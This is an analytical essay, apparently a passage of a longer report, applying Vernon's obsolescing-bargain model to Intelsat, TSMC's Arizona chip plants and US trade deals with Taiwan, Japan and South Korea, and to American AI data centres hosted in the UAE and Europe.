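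The American conditions gave the French a strong argument for an independent rocket, but they still had to win their partners' support. France had wanted such a rocket all along, while Britain thought American ones would be cheaper. GPS Daily reports that governments had pledged only 27% of the money on the eve of the meeting. They agreed the next morning because the package also included a laboratory for the Space Shuttle, which West Germany wanted, and a maritime satellite, which Britain wanted.

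The new fallback, a European rocket, was expensive. In 1970 Europe's chief negotiator, Théodore Lefèvre, estimated that developing one would cost about as much as the $1 billion Washington was asking Europe to contribute to the Shuttle. Others thought it might cost half as much, which was still at least eight times what Europe had agreed to put into Intelsat in 1964. The rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979, eleven years after NASA's answer on Symphonie and six years after the permanent Intelsat terms took effect, so it cannot have won those terms for Europe.

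Ariane later succeeded commercially. The man who proposed Arianespace, the company that sold Ariane launches, recalls in Via Satellite that Intelsat placed the first order, which he dates to 1977, two years before the first flight. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

### When a review date helps an ally

The American lead was shrinking, and the system was worth little to the Americans unless other countries connected to it. Both conditions helped Europe, and another ally might not have them. Forethought favours Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work), but points out that the United States would have less reason to trade later influence for early control if it expected its dominance in AI to grow. In Forethought's *What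 an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill draws heavily on Intelsat and prefers to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

A review date also gives the stronger side a chance to reopen the terms, so an ally that expects to fall further behind should be wary of this advice. In the example above, if the ally's expected share fell from 30 to 20 instead of rising to 45, it would do better to sign the permanent deal at the start, provided it could hold the leader to it.

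## Chip factories in Arizona: the ally as investor

Taiwan had a great deal to offer when it began bargaining with Washington over computer chips, but it also had some reason to expect that it would have less later. Europe had been in the opposite position in the Intelsat talks, where it had little to offer at first but expected to have more later. Taiwan's largest company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including almost all of those used in AI, and the United States wants to move much of that work to American soil.

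This case is the closest of the four AI cases to Vernon's original model, with TSMC as the investor and the United States as the host. But the United States is also the AI leader, and Taiwan relies on it for weapons and perhaps for survival. TSMC's leverage over Washington should shrink as each factory is built, unless the factories continue to depend on something from Taiwan.

### From one plant to twelve

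TSMC announced its first advanced American plant in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term as president. It has enlarged the plan several times since.

| Date | Total pledged | Planned in Phoenix, Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One chip plant |
| By late 2024 | $65 billion | Three chip plants |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre |
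| July 2026 | $265 billion | Ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre |

American subsidies helped with the early stages. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in the United States, the Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans in November 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), the first plant began volume production late that year, and TSMC has finished constructing the second plant's building and is installing its machines. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that production there is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. Trump broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December 2026.

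Chip makers name each generation of their technology, or process, after a length in nanometres. The number is now mostly a label, but a smaller one means a newer process that fits more computing into the same area. The first Phoenix plant uses a 4-nanometre process, and the second will use a 3-nanometre one. TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan since 2022, so Arizona will get them about five years after Taiwan did. In Taiwan, the company already sells 2-nanometre chips. Its next process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028. TSMC has promised A14 for Phoenix too, but it is unclear how many of the plants there will use it (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

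### Arizona's share of advanced chips

Arizona's output is still small. *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, puts it at up to 24,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that plants cut into chips), or about 2.3% of projected world output of advanced wafers in 2026. TSMC plans to make far more there. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2025 that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once the plants were complete, according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple Silicon supplier TSMC to speed up construction of American chip plants* (2025). That was before the latest $100 billion, but TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan, so Arizona's share may not have risen.

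The American and Taiwanese targets look incompatible. American officials have asked for 40% of chip manufacturing, by 2028 in one version of the request. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, wants the island to keep 85% of advanced capacity in 2030 and 80% in 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ongoing trade war has TSMC and Taiwan stuck*. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, TSMC's biggest customer, has said the 40% refers only to new capacity.

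Whether the 40% applies to new capacity or to all capacity makes a large difference. Suppose Taiwan has 100 units of advanced capacity, the United States has almost none, and together they add 50. If 40% of the new capacity goes to the United States, it has 20 units out of 150, or 13%, and Taiwan keeps 87%. If the United States wants 40% of all capacity, it needs 60 units, so even if it got the whole expansion, 10 existing units would have to leave Taiwan. Taipei's target is compatible with Huang's reading of the American demand, 40% of new capacity, but not with the plainer reading, 40% of all capacity.

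### What TSMC has sunk and what still comes from Taiwan

TSMC cannot move its Phoenix buildings. It could in theory ship out the machines, but that would be costly and Washington could block it. However, TSMC has not yet spent most of the $265 billion it has pledged to Arizona. Additions made since March 2025 account for $200 billion of the total. The full pledge equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at the $60–64 billion it expects to invest in 2026. When an analyst asked for a timetable on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei answered that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". Because TSMC commits to the investment in stages and sets the pace itself, it can still withhold some of the money.

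The Arizona plants also depend on continuing supply from Taiwan. TSMC develops its new processes there, and Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the capacity for it and reach volume production. Taiwanese engineers have helped run the first Phoenix plant. TSMC described their stay as temporary, but Tom's Hardware reports that it has become semi-permanent. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. TSMC's packaging plant in Phoenix should open by 2029, and until then many of the AI chips from its American wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

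These three kinds of supply won't last equally long. TSMC's own plans will end much of the dependence on Taiwanese packaging within a few years. American engineers can learn to run the plants, as Chileans learned to run copper mines, though this may take time. *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring*, an article from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, quotes scholars who doubt that the United States can quickly reproduce Taiwan's skilled workforce, and one who expects many Taiwanese engineers to be reluctant to move. Research should protect TSMC the longest, as it seems to have protected the manufacturers Kobrin studied.

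Even so, research protects TSMC less than the parts protected the investor in the worked example, where the plant was worthless without them. Chip plants stay useful after their process has aged. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 5-nanometre chips and 11% from 7-nanometre ones, compared with 3% from its newest, 2-nanometre chips. If Taiwan stopped sending new processes to Phoenix, the plants there could keep making saleable chips for years, provided they could still get materials and maintenance for their machines, some of which come from the Netherlands. The threat to withhold new processes is therefore serious, but it would take effect slowly.

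Operating abroad is also a continuing cost for TSMC. The company says expanding its overseas plants will lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and 3 to 4 later on. Three points of its $40.2 billion in quarterly revenue is about $1.2 billion, so the American grants would cover a little over five quarters of this cost. The cost includes plants outside the United States, and TSMC can afford it with a gross margin of 67.7%.

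### The agreement of 2026

In April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, including 32% on goods from Taiwan, which he later lowered to 20%. His administration was also investigating chip imports under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. In January 2026 he signed a proclamation ordering his officials to start or continue negotiating agreements on chip imports with foreign governments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026).

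The United States and Taiwan settled their main terms on 15 January. They have no formal diplomatic relations, so the American Institute in Taiwan and Taipei's representative office in the United States signed for them. Taiwanese companies would make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chips, energy and AI, and the Taiwanese government would provide $250 billion in credit guarantees. Tom's Hardware adds the two to get $500 billion, but this probably counts some money twice, because the guarantees are meant to help companies borrow for their American investments. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) pointed out that the two sides had not released the full text of the deal.

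In return, Taiwan got a tariff of 15% on most of its goods. The United States dropped its reciprocal tariffs on Taiwanese generic medicines, aircraft parts and some natural resources, and promised preferential treatment for chips under Section 232. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity during construction without paying the Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity, so a company has to keep building to keep the higher allowance. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month free of these duties during construction and 30,000 afterwards. As in Vernon's model, the investor gets its best terms before its plant is complete.

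A fuller trade agreement followed in February. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* states that Taiwan will remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers. Taiwan also plans to help raise purchases of American goods between 2025 and 2029, including $44.4 billion of gas and oil, $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines, and $25.2 billion of power and other equipment. The listed terms include no US promise to defend the island. Taiwan's government had to submit the agreement to the legislature, where its opponents have a majority. They objected that the government had negotiated under the threat of tariffs and consulted too little. They also objected that Taiwan was paying to move its industry abroad for the same 15% tariff rate that Japan and South Korea had. The allowance for chips is the best answer to the last complaint, though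 its value depends on how heavily the United States taxes chips from other countries.

### Governments first, companies second

Vernon's model has one company and one host, so it cannot describe a bargain in which chip makers build factories and the exporters of other goods get lower tariffs. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’*, proposed a two-tier model. In the first tier, the home and host governments negotiate general rules for foreign investment, directly or through international institutions. In the second, a company and the host negotiate a particular project within those rules, much as Vernon described. Ramamurti was writing about developing countries as hosts. He argued that how far the first tier opened a country to investment varied predictably across pairs of countries and across industries.

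The first tier matters here because the United States can put pressure on all of Taiwan's trade to influence where one company builds. In the worked example, the investor had a fallback of 120 before building and the host had none, so the investor got 160 of the 200. Suppose the host threatens a tariff that would cost the investor 40 on its other sales for refusing to build. The investor's fallback drops to 80, and it gets 100 + (80 − 0)/2, or 140. The tariff would probably hurt the host as well. If more expensive imports cost the host 10, its fallback is −10 and the investor gets 145.

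The investor has lost 15 or 20 before spending anything, and the host has learned no new skills. The host has deliberately worsened the investor's fallback, which differs from both decline by commitment and decline by growth. A small country with an undeveloped mine could rarely do this to a multinational, but the United States can because it buys so much. North American companies bring in about 75% of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan exports many other things to the same market. Mexico had similar leverage in 1960, on a far smaller scale, because it controlled access to its car market.

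Taiwan's security needs make its fallback worse still. The United States sells Taiwan arms but has no treaty obligation to defend it against China, which claims the island. Taiwan's negotiators had to consider how a failed trade deal might affect American support, even if nobody raised the subject. Such a threat is hard to detect from outside, so an analyst who looks only at tariffs will tend to overestimate Taiwan's bargaining power.

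Ramamurti's model fits some of the evidence. The chip industry got its own rules, as he would expect, while the general tariff was the same for Taiwan as for Japan and South Korea. But the order of events does not fit the model. TSMC announced its $12 billion plant almost six years before the two governments agreed their rules, and Wei promised Trump the extra $100 billion in the Oval Office in March 2025, ten months before the January deal. The company had already promised part of the investment that its government would soon be bargaining with. TSMC may have gained from this, since it had its own customers and tariff risks, but a ministry in Taipei that wanted to trade chip plants for security would have preferred to negotiate first.

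Ramamurti describes a first tier that sets general rules for the second, but those rules are also less settled than the model suggests. Trump set the reciprocal tariffs by executive order, which a president can amend without Congress, and Section 232 gives him wide discretion over chips. The rules may therefore change within one administration, though TSMC's investment will be sunk for decades.

### The Japanese and South Korean pledges

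Japan and South Korea also promised large investments to get their tariffs down to 15%. Taiwan's companies choose their own projects, while in the Japanese and South Korean deals the governments pledged the money and the American president picks the projects.

| | Taiwan | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $250 billion from companies and $250 billion in credit guarantees | $550 billion | $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding |
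| Who chooses the projects | The companies | The US president, after consultation | The US president, after consultation |
| Limit on the pace | The companies decide | Projects due by January 2029 | At most $20 billion a year for the $200 billion in cash |
| Penalty for refusing to pay | The companies lose their duty-free chip allowance | Higher US tariffs | Higher US tariffs |

Under the memorandum that Japan signed in September 2025, a committee led by the US commerce secretary recommends projects and the president selects them. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. If it refuses, the United States can raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two governments split a project's income equally until Japan has recovered a set amount, after which the United States takes 90%. South Korea accepted a similar split in November 2025, but it feared that paying too quickly would weaken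 its currency, so it negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year. Its $200 billion in cash will therefore take at least ten years to pay.

Neither country has paid anything close to its pledge. The first Japanese project in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheets* is a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant accounts for 6% of Japan's pledge, and its listing doesn't mean that Japan has paid for it. Japanese officials have said that most of their money will be loans and guarantees, which cost a government far less than buying shares if the projects succeed.

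When Japan and South Korea signed their memoranda, they gave up much of an investor's usual freedom to walk away, because they can now be penalized for refusing a project. By January 2026 Trump had already threatened to put tariffs on South Korean goods back up to 25%, complaining that the country's parliament had not passed the law the deal required. But both governments still hold most of the money they promised, and they may withhold the rest if an American president raises tariffs over one rejected project. TSMC has sunk more money in the United States than a government that has only signed a memorandum, but it has more control over what it does next.

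### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield", meaning that the world needs its chips too much to let anyone attack it. On this view, China would damage its own economy by starting a war that stopped the supply, and the United States would have a strong reason to come to Taiwan's aid. Pollard and Brown cite estimates that a Chinese blockade would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion and a full war $10 trillion, though chips account for only part of those losses.

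Taiwan's chip industry would plausibly make a war more damaging, but the stronger claim some people make, that chips are the only reason China has not taken the island, is hard to believe. China also refrained in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, when Taiwan had no such industry. The difficulty of an invasion and the risk of fighting the United States must explain much of its restraint.

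Taiwanese opposition politicians argue that the Arizona plants weaken the shield by giving the United States less reason to help. The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that some prominent Americans say openly that they will stop caring about Taiwan's fate once enough production has moved. It considers such talk harmful but doesn't think the shift itself will do much damage. It expects American demand for chips to grow about as fast as American production or faster, and most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future. TSMC and the Taiwanese government add that the newest technology and the research will stay on the island. They are clearly right about the present, since Arizona accounts for around 2% of advanced output.

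The disagreement about the future is about how many chips the United States would need to feel safe without Taiwan. Supplying its whole economy may take decades. If it only needs enough for its armed forces and its most important AI data centres, a much smaller supply might be enough, and 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity could be plenty. Taiwan might then lose much of its protection long before it lost its lead in chips. The Stimson Center's evidence about total demand doesn't settle this, because a government in a crisis can decide who gets the chips first.

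The Arizona plants reduce what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan, but they do little to reduce China's losses, because China could hardly count on getting the chips. They therefore weaken Taiwan's shield mainly by weakening the case for American help. However, the plants also give Arizona's politicians and companies such as Apple and Nvidia a direct interest in TSMC, much as Kennecott gave its lenders and customers an interest in its Chilean mine. That interest would extend to Taiwan itself only as long as the plants depend on Taiwanese research and engineers, so Taipei's effort to keep both at home matters more than any target for total output.

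### Has Washington asked for more?

Since TSMC's first Arizona plant opened, the United States has asked for more investment but has not seized anything or imposed a special tax. At the ceremony in December 2026, Wei joked that every meeting with Trump cost him another $100 billion, according to *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. He then announced $100 billion as though it were new. Trump concluded that the total was now $365 billion and wondered aloud why TSMC didn't round it up to $400 billion, then added that he did not want to seem to be applying pressure. The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026) reports that TSMC later told the news agency AFP the total was still $265 billion. The gap between the two totals could cause trouble if Washington later treats the higher figure as a promise.

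The treatment of Intel, an American chip maker, is a clearer example of a government reopening a deal. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. A White House official told Reuters that the administration had no similar plans for large companies that were expanding their investments in the United States, a group that included TSMC. That distinction gives a foreign company a good reason to keep expanding, since a company that stops may have its old grants questioned.

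The rival explanation is that TSMC is building in Arizona because it can sell everything it makes. Wei gave this reason for the July 2026 increase, and TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan and Japan, which Trump's tariffs can't explain. Construction in Phoenix began under Biden, before the tariffs. Demand probably explains why TSMC is building so much, while American pressure and subsidies help explain why so much of it is in Arizona, where costs are higher. The pledges alone can't show how much each contributed. A fall in demand for AI chips would be a better test. If TSMC slowed its work in Phoenix and Washington accepted the delay, the company would still have much of the leverage that Vernon says an investor has at entry. If Washington responded with tariffs or demands for shares, the bargain would be obsolescing.

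TSMC still bargains like a new investor in places where it has not yet built. It is considering a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County, Texas, and has told officials there that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor.

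## American data centres in the Gulf and Europe: the ally as host

When American companies build data centres abroad, the ally is the host, as the United States is for TSMC's investment in Arizona. Vernon's model predicts that the ally's leverage will grow once the data centres are built. It could then ask for more tax, a larger share of the computing capacity or firmer promises of access to American models.

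The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good test of the model because it is building one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. In Europe the bargain is still mostly a proposal, and writers disagree sharply about whether hosting more American data centres would give the continent leverage or take away what little it has.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Plans for the UAE-US AI Campus emerged during Trump's 2025 visit to the country. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the original design put 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

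Construction of the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build AI infrastructure. The promotional Khaleej Times article *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (June 2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected completion date for the first phase. In mid-September, Reuters reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were not yet online but were due by the end of the year.

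The cost of Stargate UAE is uncertain. The UAE's AI minister put the whole campus at more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion in early 2025 (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which seems more likely. At that price, all five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In a video, Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a possible target, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

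Reuters' sources expect the first phase to continue with extra protection, and the remaining phases to become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials are considering building some of these sites underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, says work is going as planned. If the later phases are built on separate sites, the partners will find it easier to commit to one site at a time and to stop partway.

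### Emirati money on both sides

In Abu Dhabi, much of the property that a host government could use as leverage may be Emirati-owned. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, whose subsidiary Khazna is developing the campus. To the extent that G42 pays, the UAE is investing its own money at home and has less foreign property to threaten.

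Microsoft is closer to the investor in Vernon's model. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, more than $7.9 billion of it from 2026 onwards. The UAE has committed far more in the other direction. In return for access to Nvidia's AI chips and other American technology, it agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. It has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the country, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Even a tenth of that would be about nine times what Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE.

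The UAE also committed to cutting its AI ties with China, its most obvious alternative supplier if talks with Washington failed. Other hosts have kept that alternative open. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips, but Business Standard reports that in September 2026 the Saudi AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, which anybody can download and run. Kazakhstan signed a data centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, then joined both the American and the Chinese groupings on AI within three weeks. The US State Department has since warned that members of the American group cannot be "trusted partners" while substantively engaging in rival initiatives, so hosts may not be able to work with both sides for long.

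### Freer access to chips before the campus opened

Until 10 July 2026, American companies needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. The process could take months, which gave Washington leverage over every data centre in the country. That day the department lifted the requirement for the Emirati government and for approved companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among those that no longer need licences. No other state in the Middle East has this status, not even Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

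The host's terms improved after building began, which seems to fit Vernon's prediction, but none of Stargate UAE was running yet, and the Commerce Department gave other reasons. It cited the UAE's "key role" in the war against Iran and its position as the largest American trading partner in the region. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials had been asking for freer access to chips since the last two years of the Biden administration, and asked again after the war started.

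Critics in Congress suspect that the Trump family's business interests played a part. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the family had started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or the company. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered. American companies with projects in the UAE also stood to gain from the change, much as Kennecott's lenders stood to gain from a settlement in Chile. Hosting these companies most plausibly helped the UAE by giving them that interest.

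The improvement may not last, because the Commerce Department made the change by regulation and can reverse it the same way. For G42, free access to chips is certain for only nine months, until about April 2027.

G42 is planning to become an American company with mostly American owners. The host governments Vernon described pushed foreign companies to accept local partners, whereas G42 is a local company looking for foreign ones. If the plan goes ahead, Americans will own more of the property in Abu Dhabi, which should strengthen the UAE's leverage as host. But the company that runs the project will have to answer to American shareholders and American law.

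### How long a data centre is worth seizing

A copper mine keeps its value for decades, but the most expensive equipment in a data centre does not. Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports the figures Brightman relies on for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, but by its fourth it was losing more than $4,400 a year. Old chips still work, but newer ones do far more computing with the same electricity, which is scarce. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees and puts the useful life of his company's chips and servers at five to six years.

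Suppose that a third of the $30 billion for Stargate UAE goes on land, buildings and power connections, which keep their value, and the rest on chips. If no new chips arrive and the old ones lose value at a steady rate, the site is worth the following, in billions of dollars:

| Years since the last delivery | Chips, if they last three years | Chips, if they last six years | Land, buildings and power |
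|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A host that took over the site would be seizing an asset that loses value, and it would almost certainly stop receiving new chips. Brightman's estimate probably exaggerates the loss of value, though, because it counts the cost of buying the chips. A government that had seized them would only have to cover running costs, and it might value a four-year-old chip highly if it could not get a new one.

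Seized chips are also of limited use without good models. OpenAI could shut off its service at the site remotely from the United States. The UAE would still have working but ageing chips, on which it could run weaker models, including its own Jais and K2 Think and downloaded Chinese ones. These might be enough for many government offices, so the UAE's fallback is better than Mexico's was in the 1960s, but they would not replace a frontier model.

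### Electricity, land and local law

The host country keeps control over what cannot be moved. A data centre needs constant power, and the host decides who gets it and at what price. It can also tax the site, inspect it and refuse permission to extend it. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, said in November that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets". Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) quotes him as extending this to substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access. Emirati authorities can guard a substation, but a foreign vendor can use its remote access from outside the country.

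Chips age quickly, which makes seizing them less attractive to a host but also makes delay expensive for the company. If $20 billion of chips become worthless in three years, each idle month wastes about $560 million, or about $280 million if they last six years. A host can exploit this by raising charges, without threatening a shutdown. A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so one extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs its operator about $88 million a year. With a three-year life, the chips lose $6.7 billion of value in the same year, so the operator would pay several extra cents rather than switch them off. A data centre bargain could therefore obsolesce in the ordinary way, through higher charges and taxes.

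The host's leverage should be strongest just after a large delivery of chips. It should be weakest when the chips are nearly worn out, because the company must then decide whether to fill the building again. A mining company makes this kind of choice once, at entry, while a data centre operator makes it every few years. If the host raised its prices sharply after the last delivery, the company may send the next one elsewhere.

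An empty data centre with a power connection is still worth more than bare desert because another tenant could move in, so the host's position depends on whether rival tenants exist. Power for data centres has become contentious in the United States, which gives American companies a reason to build abroad. If building at home becomes easier, the host will lose bargaining power even though nothing on its own territory has changed.

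### Hosting in return for access to models

Several writers want allies to use this position to secure frontier AI. Tom Davidson of Forethought proposes that allies build secure data centres with American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. He thinks sites abroad would also strengthen the companies against the US government, which he says threatened to destroy Anthropic in a dispute over surveillance. The companies and the allies would then share an interest in keeping access open. However, American companies must obey American law wherever their chips are, so the argument works only if foreign sites make the US government more reluctant to use that law.

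Davidson lists other ways to make a cut-off damaging to whoever imposes it, including adopting AI widely, buying shares in the AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. The UAE's experience in 2026 fits the last of these best. Wide adoption is riskier for the ally. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. An AI company that cut them off would lose a large customer, but the agencies might be unable to work without its models.

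Europe 2031, a scenario about how the continent could decline over the next five years, similarly recommends that Europe host tens of gigawatts of compute. Europe would partner with American providers on terms that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. One co-author concedes in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that European ownership would be ideal. He also thinks Europe should assume it has lost the contest to build frontier language models.

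The scenario puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5%, against 80% for the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that anyone would "definitely think twice" about restricting a continent with half of the world's compute. If the world had 100 units and Europe had five of them, Europe would need 90 more to reach half, even if nobody else built any. To reach a fifth, it would need almost 19 more, nearly four times what it has now. AI World reports that the projects planned so far would keep Europe's share at around 5% until 2031. RAND, an American research organisation, has advised the European Commission to set its targets as a share of world capacity, which is sensible if the aim is leverage. RAND calls the underlying strategy "strategic indispensability".

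The figures also don't distinguish between hosting compute and controlling it. An American company can use chips in Spain to serve customers in Texas. Washington could therefore cut off European users while American companies kept using European sites, unless a European government was prepared to interfere with the power supply or the permits. In the UAE, the same family runs the government and the leading AI company, so few people would need to agree to interfere. In the EU, member states would have to hold together against American retaliation, and the scenario suggests they probably wouldn't. In its version of 2029, the EU tries to use its strongest trade weapon against American rationing of AI but falls short of the necessary majority.

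Critics of the Europe 2031 scenario object more to its remedy than to its diagnosis. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* calls it incoherent to warn that Americans could shut off Europe's AI overnight and then propose more American infrastructure on European soil. That criticism is fair if the host's only guarantee is a promise, but less so if the host can respond when the promise is broken. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner complains that the scenario considers the danger of ignoring a real threat but not the danger of acting on a false one. A host that acts on a false threat may build power lines and give up land for data centres that nobody wants to refill with new chips.

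### Leicht's alliance and Caffarra's reply

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks allies need a stronger source of leverage than data centres. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recommended "very specifically integrating parts of your industry with American development". In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he describes the alliance he hopes for, which rests on mutual technological leverage, with each ally providing something the United States needs. His essay "Alliance Engine" applies this to Europe. American laboratories would supply the models, European manufacturers would supply the data and practical knowledge, and governments would encourage joint ventures between them. Neither side could exploit the other, because each would depend on the other.

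The competition economist Cristina Caffarra replied in October 2026 with *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra 2026), which argues that the question is who will control the combined system once the model is inside the factory, and that a well-drafted contract cannot settle it. She thinks Europe has already lost this struggle in cloud computing. She sees the plan as "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory", and wants Europe to build its own chain of compute, models and services. By her account, Leicht's essay accepts that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy", so the two agree that hosting is not enough.

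Their disagreement is about how the fallbacks change after the companies integrate. Suppose a German toolmaker and an American AI company could earn 100 together. Without a deal, the toolmaker would make 30 and the AI company 20, so an even split of the gains gives them 55 and 45. The toolmaker then hands over its data and rebuilds its production around the model. If the venture broke up now, the AI company could take what it had learned to another manufacturer and make 50, while the toolmaker would make only 10. In the next round of talks, an even split of the gains gives the AI company 70 and the toolmaker 30.

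Caffarra fears this outcome, which is the plainest case of decline by commitment because nobody can take back data that a model has already learned from. Leicht's hope is reasonable if the AI company needs fresh data from working factories every month, so that the data becomes a continuing supply, and if the toolmaker can switch to another company's model without rebuilding its production. The fallbacks then stay near 30 and 20, and the split changes little. Exclusive partnerships are riskier for the toolmaker, because it gives up other models while its partner may still work with manufacturers in other industries.

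Davidson suggests that the user of AI might do well because producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create, and competing AI companies may push each other's prices down. Caffarra's example of the cloud points to the opposite conclusion, but a factory's process knowledge may be harder to copy than an office's files. The evidence so far doesn't settle which comparison is better. Caffarra's alternative takes time and money, and European industry will need good models while it waits. Mistral, a French AI company, released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, so Europe has a fallback, though it is still behind the American frontier.

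### Terms that could hold after construction

When the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, a contract with the company could not have kept the model available. The terms most likely to last are those the host can enforce on its own territory, without help from the US government.

| Term | How the host could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises access to its models | Its courts could award damages against the company's local property | Washington can forbid the company to deliver |
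| The US government promises access | Hardly at all | A later government can change the rules |
| The host owns some of the chips | It already has them | They age, and replacements come from the United States |
| Higher electricity charges if access stops | It controls the supply | The company may not refill the site |
| Permission for each new phase depends on access | It can refuse permission | It works only while the company wants to expand |

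The last two terms are the most promising, because they tie the host's continuing supply of power and land to the company's continuing supply of models. They also let the company limit its losses, so they are less likely than a threat of seizure to deter it from building. Linking each phase to access would suit the redesigned Emirati project well. Neither term binds the American government directly, but both give American companies a reason to lobby it.

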